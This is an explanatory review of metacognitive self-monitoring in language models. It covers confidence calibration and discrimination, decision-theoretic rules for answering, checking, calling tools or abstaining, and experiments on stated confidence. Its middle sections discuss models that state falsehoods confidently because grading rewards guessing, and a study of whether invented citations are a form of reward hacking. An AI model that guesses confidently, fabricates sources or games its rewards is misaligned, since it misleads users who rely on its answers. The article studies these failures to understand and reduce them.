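# Metacognitive monitoring in language models: checking answers, judging what is at stake, and deciding when to use tools

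## What self-monitoring means for a language model

Metacognition is the assessment and regulation of one's own thinking. A student uses it when she notices that she has not understood a chapter and rereads it. Psychologists have studied metacognition in people since the 1970s. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have asked whether anything similar happens in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask whether a model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, consider how serious an error would be, check its work, and use outside software for tasks it cannot do alone. This matters because people now bring medical and legal questions to these systems, and a wrong answer often reads as fluently as a right one.

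### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate the step with the words "So long and thanks for". In their simplified example the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A separate and much simpler procedure then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, which makes for repetitive text, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Developers commonly adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, written τ, by which they divide each score u before applying softmax:

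p(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

A temperature of τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At τ = 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it rises to 0.95. The program then appends the chosen token to the text, feeds the whole text back into the model, and computes the probabilities for the next position.

Nothing in this loop compares a sentence with the world. The probabilities concern which token comes next, and they bear on truth only indirectly: a model that splits its probability between "210 mg" and "0.21 g" looks doubtful about each, although the two are the same dose. Nor does the loop have a separate stage at which the model inspects a finished answer. Any self-assessment has to take place within the computation of some next token or in further text. (Whether the loop also rules out planning ahead is a separate dispute, on which measurements inside networks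 bear.)

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) explains how this helps. Each pass through the network can do only a limited amount of computation, and only the tokens last from one pass to the next. A model that writes down an intermediate result can therefore build on it later and solve problems too large for any single pass. Self-checking works the same way, since once a model has written "that seems too high", the remark is part of the input to everything that follows. But the remark is still generated text, and it need not accurately describe what the network computed. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, a label assigns the reasoning to an "analysis" channel and the answer to a "final" channel, and the model generates both in the same way, token by token.

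A tool call is also generated text. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model first writes a short note that it needs the weather function. It then generates a header naming that function as the recipient, followed by the argument "San Francisco" and a special token that signals the surrounding program to stop generating. Ordinary software runs the function, inserts the result (sunny, 20 degrees) into the text as a new message, and restarts generation. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model therefore chooses between a tool and a direct answer through the tokens it generates at that point.

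### Monitoring and control

Most of this research borrows its basic distinction from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta level starts, continues or ends an action at the object level. Control by itself brings back no information, so the two are logically independent, and a system may have one without the other. Nelson and Narens illustrate monitoring without control with a time traveller who is allowed to watch history but not to affect it.

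People do not always coordinate monitoring and control well. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure of perfect recall. They later recalled 49 percent of the items. Either they misjudged how well they had learned the items or they stopped before they felt sure, and we cannot tell which from the recall score alone.

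Nelson and Narens also treated people's reports about their own minds as behaviour to be explained. They approached introspection as a student of optics approaches a telescope, examining it to find out where it distorts rather than trusting it to give a true picture, as an astronomer may. The same approach works for language models. When a model generates "I am 90 percent sure", researchers can measure how often such statements accompany right answers without assuming that the sentence describes anything inside the network.

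The two levels are harder to apply to language models. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) builds them explicitly, with attempts at a problem as the object level and self-assessments plus a learned rule for acting on them as the meta level. An ordinary model has no such visible parts. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that human confidence is thought to rest on a separate evaluation of the first judgment, and that a language model may not form such an evaluation unless prompted to.

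Behaviour alone also can't always show whether a model lacks monitoring or control. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, had 20 models answer questions and then keep or withdraw each answer. Five kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. This is consistent with monitoring without control, as Cacioli says, but a model with no monitoring would do the same.

Researchers also use the word "metacognition" well beyond this framework. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, surveyed the field and found no clear definition and no consensus. Some researchers mean the ability to judge one's competence from internal representations. Others mean a model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true, or its ability to maintain performance by changing strategy when the task changes. Often the word refers to little more than prompting a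 model to reflect on its output and revise it. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, make a similar complaint and propose using the term functionally, without implying conscious introspection or subjective awareness.

Metacognition here means the functions of assessing and regulating one's own thinking, with no claim about consciousness. Monitoring means estimating how well one is doing, and control means using that estimate to act. Ji and colleagues count monitoring as metacognitive only where its result is available for later evaluation or control. A looser definition without this condition seems preferable, since a large part of what researchers are trying to find out is whether models act on what they register about themselves.

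### One question, four abilities

Suppose a nurse asks a model for a single dose of an antibiotic for a child who weighs 14 kilograms. The model recalls a rate of 15 milligrams per kilogram, multiplies, and arrives at 210 milligrams. (The figures are invented.)

Monitoring here means estimating how likely the answer is to be right, since the model may have misremembered the rate or made a mistake in the multiplication. Researchers call this estimate confidence and measure it in several ways. They can ask the model to state a percentage, read the probabilities of the answer's tokens, ask the question many times and count how often the answers agree, or look inside the network. These measures can differ. Steyvers and Peters report that confidence read from token probabilities generally separates right answers from wrong ones better than confidence stated in words.

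Suppose a model estimates a 0.85 probability that its answer is correct. That is high enough for a pub quiz, but probably not for a question about a child's medicine. The stakes should change how high the estimate must be before the model answers without further checking, but not the estimate itself. A model that stated a lower confidence merely because the question sounded dangerous would be confusing its confidence with the threshold for answering.

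Next the model can check its work. Redoing the multiplication may catch an arithmetic error, but it won't fix a misremembered rate, because the model is likely to recall the same wrong figure again. Revising an answer without new information from outside is called intrinsic self-correction.

The model has to get new information from the right tool. It can check the multiplication with a calculator, but it needs a drug reference to check the rate. To choose between them, it has to identify where the doubt lies as well as how large it is, so a confidence score of 0.85 alone doesn't help. If the dose depends on the child's kidney function and the nurse has not mentioned it, no tool can supply that information, and the model should ask for it or abstain, meaning decline to answer. Liu and colleagues give similar reasons for answering "I don't know" in clinical cases: conflicting evidence, missing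 information about the patient, or a question outside the system's scope.

A model might do well at all of this just because it has learned that questions about doses call for caution. Later experiments are designed to distinguish reliance on such surface cues from self-knowledge.

### Calibration, discrimination and threshold

Confidence can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual share of right answers. For example, of the answers given with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

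Take three imaginary models that each answer the same ten dosing questions, with six answers right and four wrong.

| Model | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 for all | 0.6 for all | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.8 for four, 0.4 for two | 0.8 for one, 0.4 for three | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.95 for all | 0.90 for all | 0.93 | 1.00 |

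A model that gives every answer 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes this point with the same constant confidence of 0.6.

Model A's problem appears when someone sets a threshold, the level of confidence at which a model switches from one action to another (signal detection studies call it the criterion). If model A answers whenever its confidence is at least 0.5, it answers all ten questions and gets four wrong. With a threshold of 0.7, it answers none. No threshold keeps the six right answers and removes the four wrong ones.

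Model C has the opposite fault. Its confidence is far too high, yet a threshold of 0.92 would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, if users knew to set it there. A hospital that wanted 80 percent certainty and took the scores at face value would set the threshold at 0.8 and accept every wrong dose. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) constructs both cases with two answers each and concludes that calibration and discrimination are logically independent. Calibration matters for working out a threshold from the stakes, and discrimination limits how well any threshold can work.

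Real systems look more like model B, which is as well calibrated as model A. With a threshold of 0.6, model B answers five questions and gets one wrong, so its error rate falls from 40 to 20 percent, but it also withholds two of its six right answers. Yona and colleagues ran a larger simulation of this trade-off, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an initial error rate of 25 percent. Cutting errors to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, about 28 percent were still discarded, and the share fell below 5 percent only at 0.95 or more. The exact percentages depend on the simulated data, but 0.71 and 0.85 are realistic AUROCs, since most values in the studies of factual questions that Yona and colleagues reviewed were between 0.70 and 0.85.

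### Tool need and the inside of the network

Whether a model should call a tool depends on what it can do without one. Anthropic's guide sorts cases by the kind of task, recommending tools for sending an email or fetching current prices but not for translation or general knowledge. That works when all models have the same ability without a tool, as with reporting today's weather. It works less well for a long multiplication or an obscure fact, which one model handles easily and another gets wrong.

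*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines tool need relative to a given model, which needs a tool for a question if it cannot reliably answer without one. The researchers asked each model every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as needed if the model failed even once. On the same 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 578 and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B for 2,085. This standard is strict, since a model that gets a question right 95 percent of the time has only about a 60 percent chance of passing all ten runs. Some questions counted as needing a tool carry only a modest risk of error, so whether they justify a call depends on the stakes. Needing a tool, by this definition, also does not mean the tool would help. Tool overuse therefore covers both calls that were not needed and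 calls that could not have helped.

Ten trial runs can show an experimenter what a model can do, but the model has to decide whether to use a tool before any such trial. To find out whether it has the relevant information at that moment, researchers examine its hidden states, the numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from these numbers. Cheng and colleagues trained probes that convert a weighted sum of the numbers into a probability that the model needs a tool, then tested them on the 30 percent of questions they had held back. A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can predict this need from the hidden states, but the prediction may rely on something correlated with need, such as the length of the numbers in an arithmetic problem. It also does not establish that the network uses the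 information the probe reads. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model is generating and observing whether its behaviour changes, for example whether it calls the calculator more often.

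## Theory: when it pays to answer, check, call a tool or abstain

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a way to calculate how confident a model should be before it answers. The calculation requires a score for each outcome. A simple scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts λ points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for abstaining, where the penalty λ represents the stakes.

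### The threshold for answering

Let c be the probability that the answer is right. Answering earns 1 with probability c and loses λ with probability 1 − c, so its expected payoff is

c − λ(1 − c) = c(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive this threshold as the standard for a test of language models. The threshold is 0.50 at λ = 1, 0.91 at λ = 10 and 0.99 at λ = 100. At a confidence of 0.85, answering is worthwhile when λ is below about 5.7.

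By the same algebra, a model that ignores the rule loses, on average, (1 + λ) times the distance between its confidence and the threshold. Answering at a confidence of 0.85 scores an average of 0.65 points less than abstaining when λ is 10, and over 14 points less when λ is 100.

All this assumes that c is the real probability of being right. The hospital's requirement of 80 percent certainty is equivalent to setting λ at 4. If the hospital trusted the inflated confidence of the imaginary model C, the model's six right doses and four wrong ones would score 6 − (4 × 4) = −10, which is worse than abstaining every time.

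### Adding a tool

Now suppose the model can call a tool that raises its chance of being right from p to q. The call costs k, in the same points, for the money and the delay. There are three options:

- answer directly: p − λ(1 − p)
- call the tool, then answer: q − λ(1 − q) − k
- abstain: 0

With p = 0.8, q = 0.95 and k = 0.2, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| Penalty λ | Answer directly | Call the tool | Abstain | Best choice |
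|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.745 | 0 | Answer directly |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | Call the tool |
| 10 | −1.20 | 0.25 | 0 | Call the tool |
| 100 | −19.20 | −4.25 | 0 | Abstain |

The model's confidence in its own answer is 0.8 in every row, but the best choice changes twice as λ rises. Calling the tool beats answering directly when (1 + λ)(q − p) is greater than k, because each error avoided gains a point and saves a penalty. In this example, calling is better than answering directly once λ passes one third, and better than abstaining until λ reaches 15. The best choice also depends on the tool's accuracy. At λ = 10, a tool that raised accuracy only to 0.9 would have an expected payoff of −0.3, so the model should abstain.

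Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, divide the decision into need, utility and affordability, which correspond roughly to how low p is, how far q exceeds it, and whether the gain covers k. They point out that need limits utility, since a tool can't improve on an answer that is already certain to be right. In the example at λ = 0.1, even a perfect tool would gain only 0.22 points, barely more than k. When a budget allows only a fixed number of calls, they are best used on the questions with the largest gains, so a call that would be worthwhile on its own may still be a poor use of the budget.

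Wu and colleagues also note that a model can estimate need from the task and its own abilities, but utility depends on the tool as well, so even perfect self-knowledge would not be enough to estimate utility. A tool can even make q lower than p. In one of their tests, web search worsened GPT-OSS-120B's answers on 48 of the 150 questions it had handled well unaided.

The gain is also hard to learn from experience. *ToolGate* (2026) defines the value of a call as the probability of a right final answer with the call minus the probability without it. An agent either makes the call or doesn't, so its records never contain this difference, and *ToolGate* trains a substitute measure instead. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) uses a separate estimator to supply the probabilities, and the language model weighs the value of what further exploration might find against the resources it would use.

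The three-way comparison leaves out the option of calling the tool and then abstaining. Suppose a drug reference has the right dose in 95 percent of cases and visibly has no entry in the rest. The model can answer when it finds an entry and abstain when it doesn't, for an expected payoff of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, however large λ is. If the reference instead gave a wrong dose in the other 5 percent of cases, with no sign of the error, it would be useless at λ = 100.

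### What a check is worth

A model can also put more effort into its own answer, for instance by redoing a calculation. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a general theory of such choices, called rational metareasoning, which treats each computation as an action. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from doing it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computing. The agent keeps thinking while some computation has positive value, and then it acts. The theory is close to Ronald Howard's older information value theory, but *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that Howard's theory concerns external information rather than information that results from thinking.

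If the agent will act right after one more computation, the value is

(expected payoff of the best action afterwards) − (payoff of the best action now) − cost

Suppose a model is 0.8 confident and can run a check that passes 90 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, at a cost of 0.05. A pass raises its confidence to 0.90, and a failure lowers it to 0.40. At λ = 0.1 the threshold is 0.09, so the model will answer either way and the check wastes 0.05 points. At λ = 5 the threshold is 0.83. Without the check the model should abstain and earn nothing, but with it the model can answer after a pass, for an expected 0.27 points after costs. A check has value only if some result would change what the model does. (The example leaves out the chance of replacing a failed answer with a better one. How often revision repairs answers, and how often it spoils good ones, is a matter for experiments.)

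*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the theory to written reasoning, weighing the benefit of a computation against the extra text it requires. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same weighing of benefits and drawbacks to tools and verification, but cautions that a computation in the original theory has no effect outside the agent, whereas a tool may return information and carry out an action in the same call. The theory fits looking up a dose well enough, but it fits less well when the model sends an email to ask about the dose, because the model can't take the email back.

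### The regress and how to stop it

Estimating the value of a check also takes computation. An agent could ask whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end. Even a single exact estimate is usually out of reach, because it assumes the agent will continue optimally after the check, and working out how to do that means considering every sequence of computations that might follow. Russell and Wefald recognised this themselves.

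Later researchers used approximations, two of which appear in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021). One breaks the problem into smaller ones that each compare a single action with its best alternative. The other, a "myopic" approximation, values each computation as if deliberation would end right after it.

The myopic rule takes little computation, but it can stop too early. With the same check at λ = 10, the threshold is 0.91. One pass would raise confidence only to 0.90, so a myopic agent sees no value in checking and abstains. Two passes would raise it to 0.95. An agent that planned for both checks, running the second only if the first passed, could expect about 0.24 points after the deductions for checking. This calculation assumes that the two checks make errors independently, which is doubtful when a model rereads its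 own work, because it may repeat the same mistake.

Approximations end the regress because the agent applies them without deliberating about whether to. The agent can also learn such a rule ahead of time. Russell and Wefald worked out how to prepare parts of the metareasoning in advance, so that estimates take little computation when the agent needs them. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, which Russell wrote with Devika Subramanian in 1995, considers the optimality of whole programs rather than single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if it does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. Such a program may still make some poor choices, because the computation needed to find better ones would make it perform worse elsewhere.

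This seems the most natural way to apply the theory to language models. A model can use tools well without calculating the value of each call. Training could give it a tendency to write "let me check that" in roughly the right places, which would take almost no computation. Whether it does depends on what training rewards.

### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have been rewarding the wrong thing. They first explain why hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, arise when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model can learn the patterns in spelling, but birthdays follow no such pattern, so it can learn them only from text that mentions them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20 percent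 of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to reply "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that this has not solved the problem because most benchmarks reward guessing. These standard tests, which developers use to compare models, mostly give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is the scheme above with λ = 0, so the threshold is zero. Whatever the test-taker believes, at least one answer has some chance of being right, so guessing that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

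The expanded version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but a penalty of 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

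Kalai and colleagues also had four frontier models generate two answers and abstain if the answers disagreed. This safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would discard it. But with a one-point penalty for errors, it raised the model's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

They propose keeping the existing benchmarks but stating the scoring in each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, if an error costs 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. With open rubrics, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it sounds because the models followed a different procedure there, choosing the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

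The same calculation applies to tools. If neither errors nor tool calls are penalized, any call that raises accuracy is worth making, however slightly it helps. Accuracy scores therefore encourage guessing when no tool is available and may encourage tool overuse when one is. Kalai and colleagues note that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model whose search finds nothing useful still scores best by guessing.

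### How far the argument reaches

It is a theorem that "I don't know" answers do worse than guesses under right-or-wrong grading, but there is weaker evidence that this grading causes models to guess. OpenAI acknowledges in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that shares the paper's title, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes two ways they might contribute: developers may use a benchmark to choose among finished models, or they may use its questions as a reward during training, where every refusal scores zero. Only the second acts on the model's individual answers, so it should have a much stronger influence.

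A third explanation for why models guess doesn't depend on benchmarks. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, places the incentive in training as a whole, where a lucky guess is rewarded and a wrong one goes unpenalised. On this view, the puzzle is why models ever decline to guess. The claim about wrong guesses is not quite accurate for the first stage of training, which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to the text that actually comes next. A model that doesn't know a birthday therefore does best by spreading its probability over many dates. The generation loop then samples one of those dates, and the reader sees it stated as fact.

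In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether language models invent citations because training rewards it or only because they can't recall real ones. He put 900 questions to twelve openly available models from different stages of training. Some questions called for real but obscure sources and others for sources that do not exist. He expected the two kinds of question to produce different results if rewards drove the invention, and similar results if failed recall was the only cause. Invented citations rose from 4.8 percent before the later stages of training to 56.7 percent after them, and asking for sources raised the rate sharply only in models that had been through those stages. But the two kinds of question did not show the predicted difference. Naboulsi concludes that an effect of reward is possible but unproven, because obedience to a request for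 citations could produce the same pattern. A proper test would change the reward during training.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this approach, arguing that no reward can teach a transformer, the type of network behind these models, when to abstain. They say a transformer must always produce a next token and has no internal mechanism for withholding an answer, and that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not knowledge. They conclude that only an external checker can prevent hallucinations.

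The first point proves little, since "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it as a pattern, but deny that the pattern can track what the model doesn't know. GPT-5-mini's results count against that denial. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, it answered nearly everything and got 21.8 percent right, up from 16.0 percent when it had declined 63 percent of the questions. So it was right on roughly 9 percent of the questions it had declined, compared with 43 percent of those it had chosen to answer. These figures are approximate because they treat two separate runs as one, but they suggest that it mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. An external checker may still be more reliable, but its success can't show that the model has no useful internal signal.

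*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position that fits the evidence better. Models hallucinate at a baseline rate because of limits on what they can learn and flaws in their data, and grading then amplifies that rate. Better grading would not remove the baseline, and it would do little for a model that is poor at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

Another limit, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely say how serious an error would be. A wrong figure for the load limit of a lift is dangerous, while a wrong guess about an acronym is only a nuisance, but neither question comes with a value of λ. Outside a test, a model has to infer the stakes as well as its own chance of being right.

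These derivations describe the best choice for an agent that has the right probabilities and aims for the highest score. Training guarantees neither, so the derivations can't establish whether any actual model follows the rules. When Wang and colleagues put the penalty in the prompt and raised it from 0.1 to 100, the models they tested still answered almost everything.

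## Experiments that ask models to rate their own answers

Researchers usually test how informative a model's confidence is by having the model answer questions with known answers and rate its confidence in each response. They then compare the ratings with whether the responses were correct to measure calibration and discrimination. In most of these experiments, the ratings do better than chance, though often not by much.

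### Three sources of confidence

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic established the method for these experiments in 2022 with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model a question and an answer it had produced, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability the model gave to "True" as its confidence. Large models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, and did better when they first saw several of their other attempts at the question.

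Many companies do not give outsiders access to token probabilities, so researchers now usually ask a model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase such as "highly likely". When a model writes long reasoning first, the answer is nearly settled by the end of it, so the probability of the answer token shows little about any earlier uncertainty.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. In four models answering without written reasoning, the probabilities of the answer options discriminated better between correct and incorrect answers, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.50 to 0.68 for stated confidence. This advantage disappeared in reasoning models, where stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Steyvers and Peters's claim that token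 probabilities usually discriminate better may therefore hold mainly for models that answer without written reasoning.

Token probabilities can also be badly inflated. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 made 554 choices in a placement task and got 53 percent right. Its token probabilities averaged 97 percent and its stated confidence averaged 55 percent, although both separated right choices from wrong ones about equally well (AUROC of about 0.65). Lowering the average token probability to 53 percent required a temperature of 16.5.

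The third method, counting how often repeated answers agree, needs neither token probabilities nor self-reports. But it multiplies the computation and misses errors the model repeats every time. Liu and colleagues found almost no systematic work on how the choice among these methods affects results.

The rating scale also affects how useful the ratings are. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai (2026) in which more than 75 percent of ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale of 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings.

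### Separating knowledge from self-knowledge

Most scores for confidence depend partly on how much the model knows. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but Gemini got 83 percent of the questions right and Claude 76 percent. If each model had given its own average accuracy as its confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and Claude 0.182. Despite the equal scores, Claude's ratings therefore improved on that baseline by about twice as much as Gemini's.

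Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate the two abilities. Suppose a model has to judge whether claims are true or false, and half of them are true. Let H be the share of true claims that it calls true, and F the share of false claims that it calls true. Its skill at the task is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2.

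The theory also predicts how well confidence ratings should separate right from wrong answers if they use all the evidence behind those answers. Meta-d′ reverses this calculation: it is the d′ that would produce the observed ratings if they used all that evidence. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, the ratings use all the available evidence, and a lower ratio means that some of it is lost. Three more imaginary models, which rate their confidence only as high or low, show the difference.

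| Model | Share right | d′ | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | AUROC | meta-d′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 84% | 2 | 59% | 14% | 0.73 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 84% | 2 | 59% | 36% | 0.62 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F | 69% | 1 | 59% | 36% | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |

Models E and F have the same AUROC, but model F's ratings are as accurate as its weaker evidence allows, while model E's ratings use only half of its evidence. Model D has a higher AUROC than model F only because it has more knowledge.

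*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends using the ratio where possible, but notes recent challenges to the view that it is independent of skill at the task. A more basic problem is that d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, so H and F are undefined for an open-ended question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?"

Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that calculating the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ for open-ended answers forces it close to 1, because both values then come from the same table of confidence against correctness. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities on short factual questions and 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence. The higher figures may be partly an artefact of this calculation, which casts doubt on the comparison.

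Cacioli used the ratio in an earlier version of the study, then replaced it with the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. Across four small open models answering trivia questions, confidence measured by token probabilities removed between 15 and 30 percent of that uncertainty. The new measure ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

Earlier versions of Cacioli's study reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was, but this pattern disappeared when the marking was corrected in July 2026. The original automatic marker had rejected many right answers that came inside longer sentences, missing 53 percent of one model's right answers and 26 percent of another's.

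### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery has 524 items in six tasks, including learning invented words, judging factual claims and comparing magnitudes. The 20 models tested chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. The main score, taken from five of the tasks, is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. A model that keeps every answer, or withdraws every answer, scores zero.

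Eight models averaged 15 points or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, at 39 points, while GPT-5.4 had 28 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had −1. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91 to 99 percent of its answers, although nearly all of them were right on four of the five tasks.

Some of these scores are based on very few errors. Sonnet's scores ranged from 8 points on word learning to 93 on comparing magnitudes, but it got only two of the 88 magnitude items wrong. Withdrawing both of those answers and six of the 86 right ones would produce the 93 points. Cacioli also gave each item only once. Shifting the cut-offs between the behavioural profiles by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models.

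In the word-learning task, 17 of the 20 models got all six trick items wrong, and they kept and bet on every one of those answers. Six items is a small sample, but the same failure appeared in models from several companies.

Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and self-monitoring as largely inverted, but reports a correlation of only 0.16 between the two scores, which suggests they are roughly unrelated. Cacioli supports the claim of inversion by citing the inverse pattern that appeared in the trivia study before the correction removed it.

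### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Confidence may not be the best rating to ask a model for. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks, from coding and mathematics to recognising emotions. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to its goals, and confidence. The researchers treated these ratings only as possible predictors of failure and did not assume that a model feels effort or esteem.

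Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did, with high effort counting as a sign of failure. Replacing confidence with the best single rating raised the average AUROC by 7 to 10 points, depending on the models and the difficulty of the tasks. Part of this gain comes from picking the best rating afterwards, which could never do worse than confidence alone because confidence was one of the seven ratings. But selection does not explain the whole gain, since effort also added the most information when the researchers combined each rating with confidence.

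Ratings of effort predicted failure best on tasks that needed reasoning, while ratings of ability and confidence were better for recalling facts. This makes sense, since a model can fail to recall a name without much effort. Ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals added little. A plain average of all the ratings predicted failure worse than confidence alone, but a statistical model that learned from marked answers how to weight the ratings did better.

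### What stated confidence tracks

Kumaran's main experiment tested whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. Each of eight models answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of what would follow. In a separate step, Kumaran showed the model the question and its answer again, and the model either gave the answer to an imaginary user or abstained. Kumaran then measured how well the same ratings predicted correctness and how well they predicted abstention.

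The ratings predicted whether a model would abstain better than they predicted whether its answer was correct. Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format, the AUROC was 0.16 higher on average for abstention than for correctness. With option probabilities, there was no reliable difference between the two AUROCs.

As Kumaran acknowledges, a model's confidence can predict abstention better than correctness even if it reflects only the evidence for the answer. This will happen if the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that option probabilities could account for. In the models without written reasoning, what remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

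Kumaran interprets the remainder as readiness to commit to an answer. It might also come from rereading, because the model sees the question and answer again before it rates the answer and decides whether to give it, whereas the option probabilities come from the moment of answering. Either way, a stated 90 percent partly reflects something other than the chance of being right. The case is weaker for reasoning models, because their option probabilities are a poor measure of the evidence that Kumaran wanted to remove.

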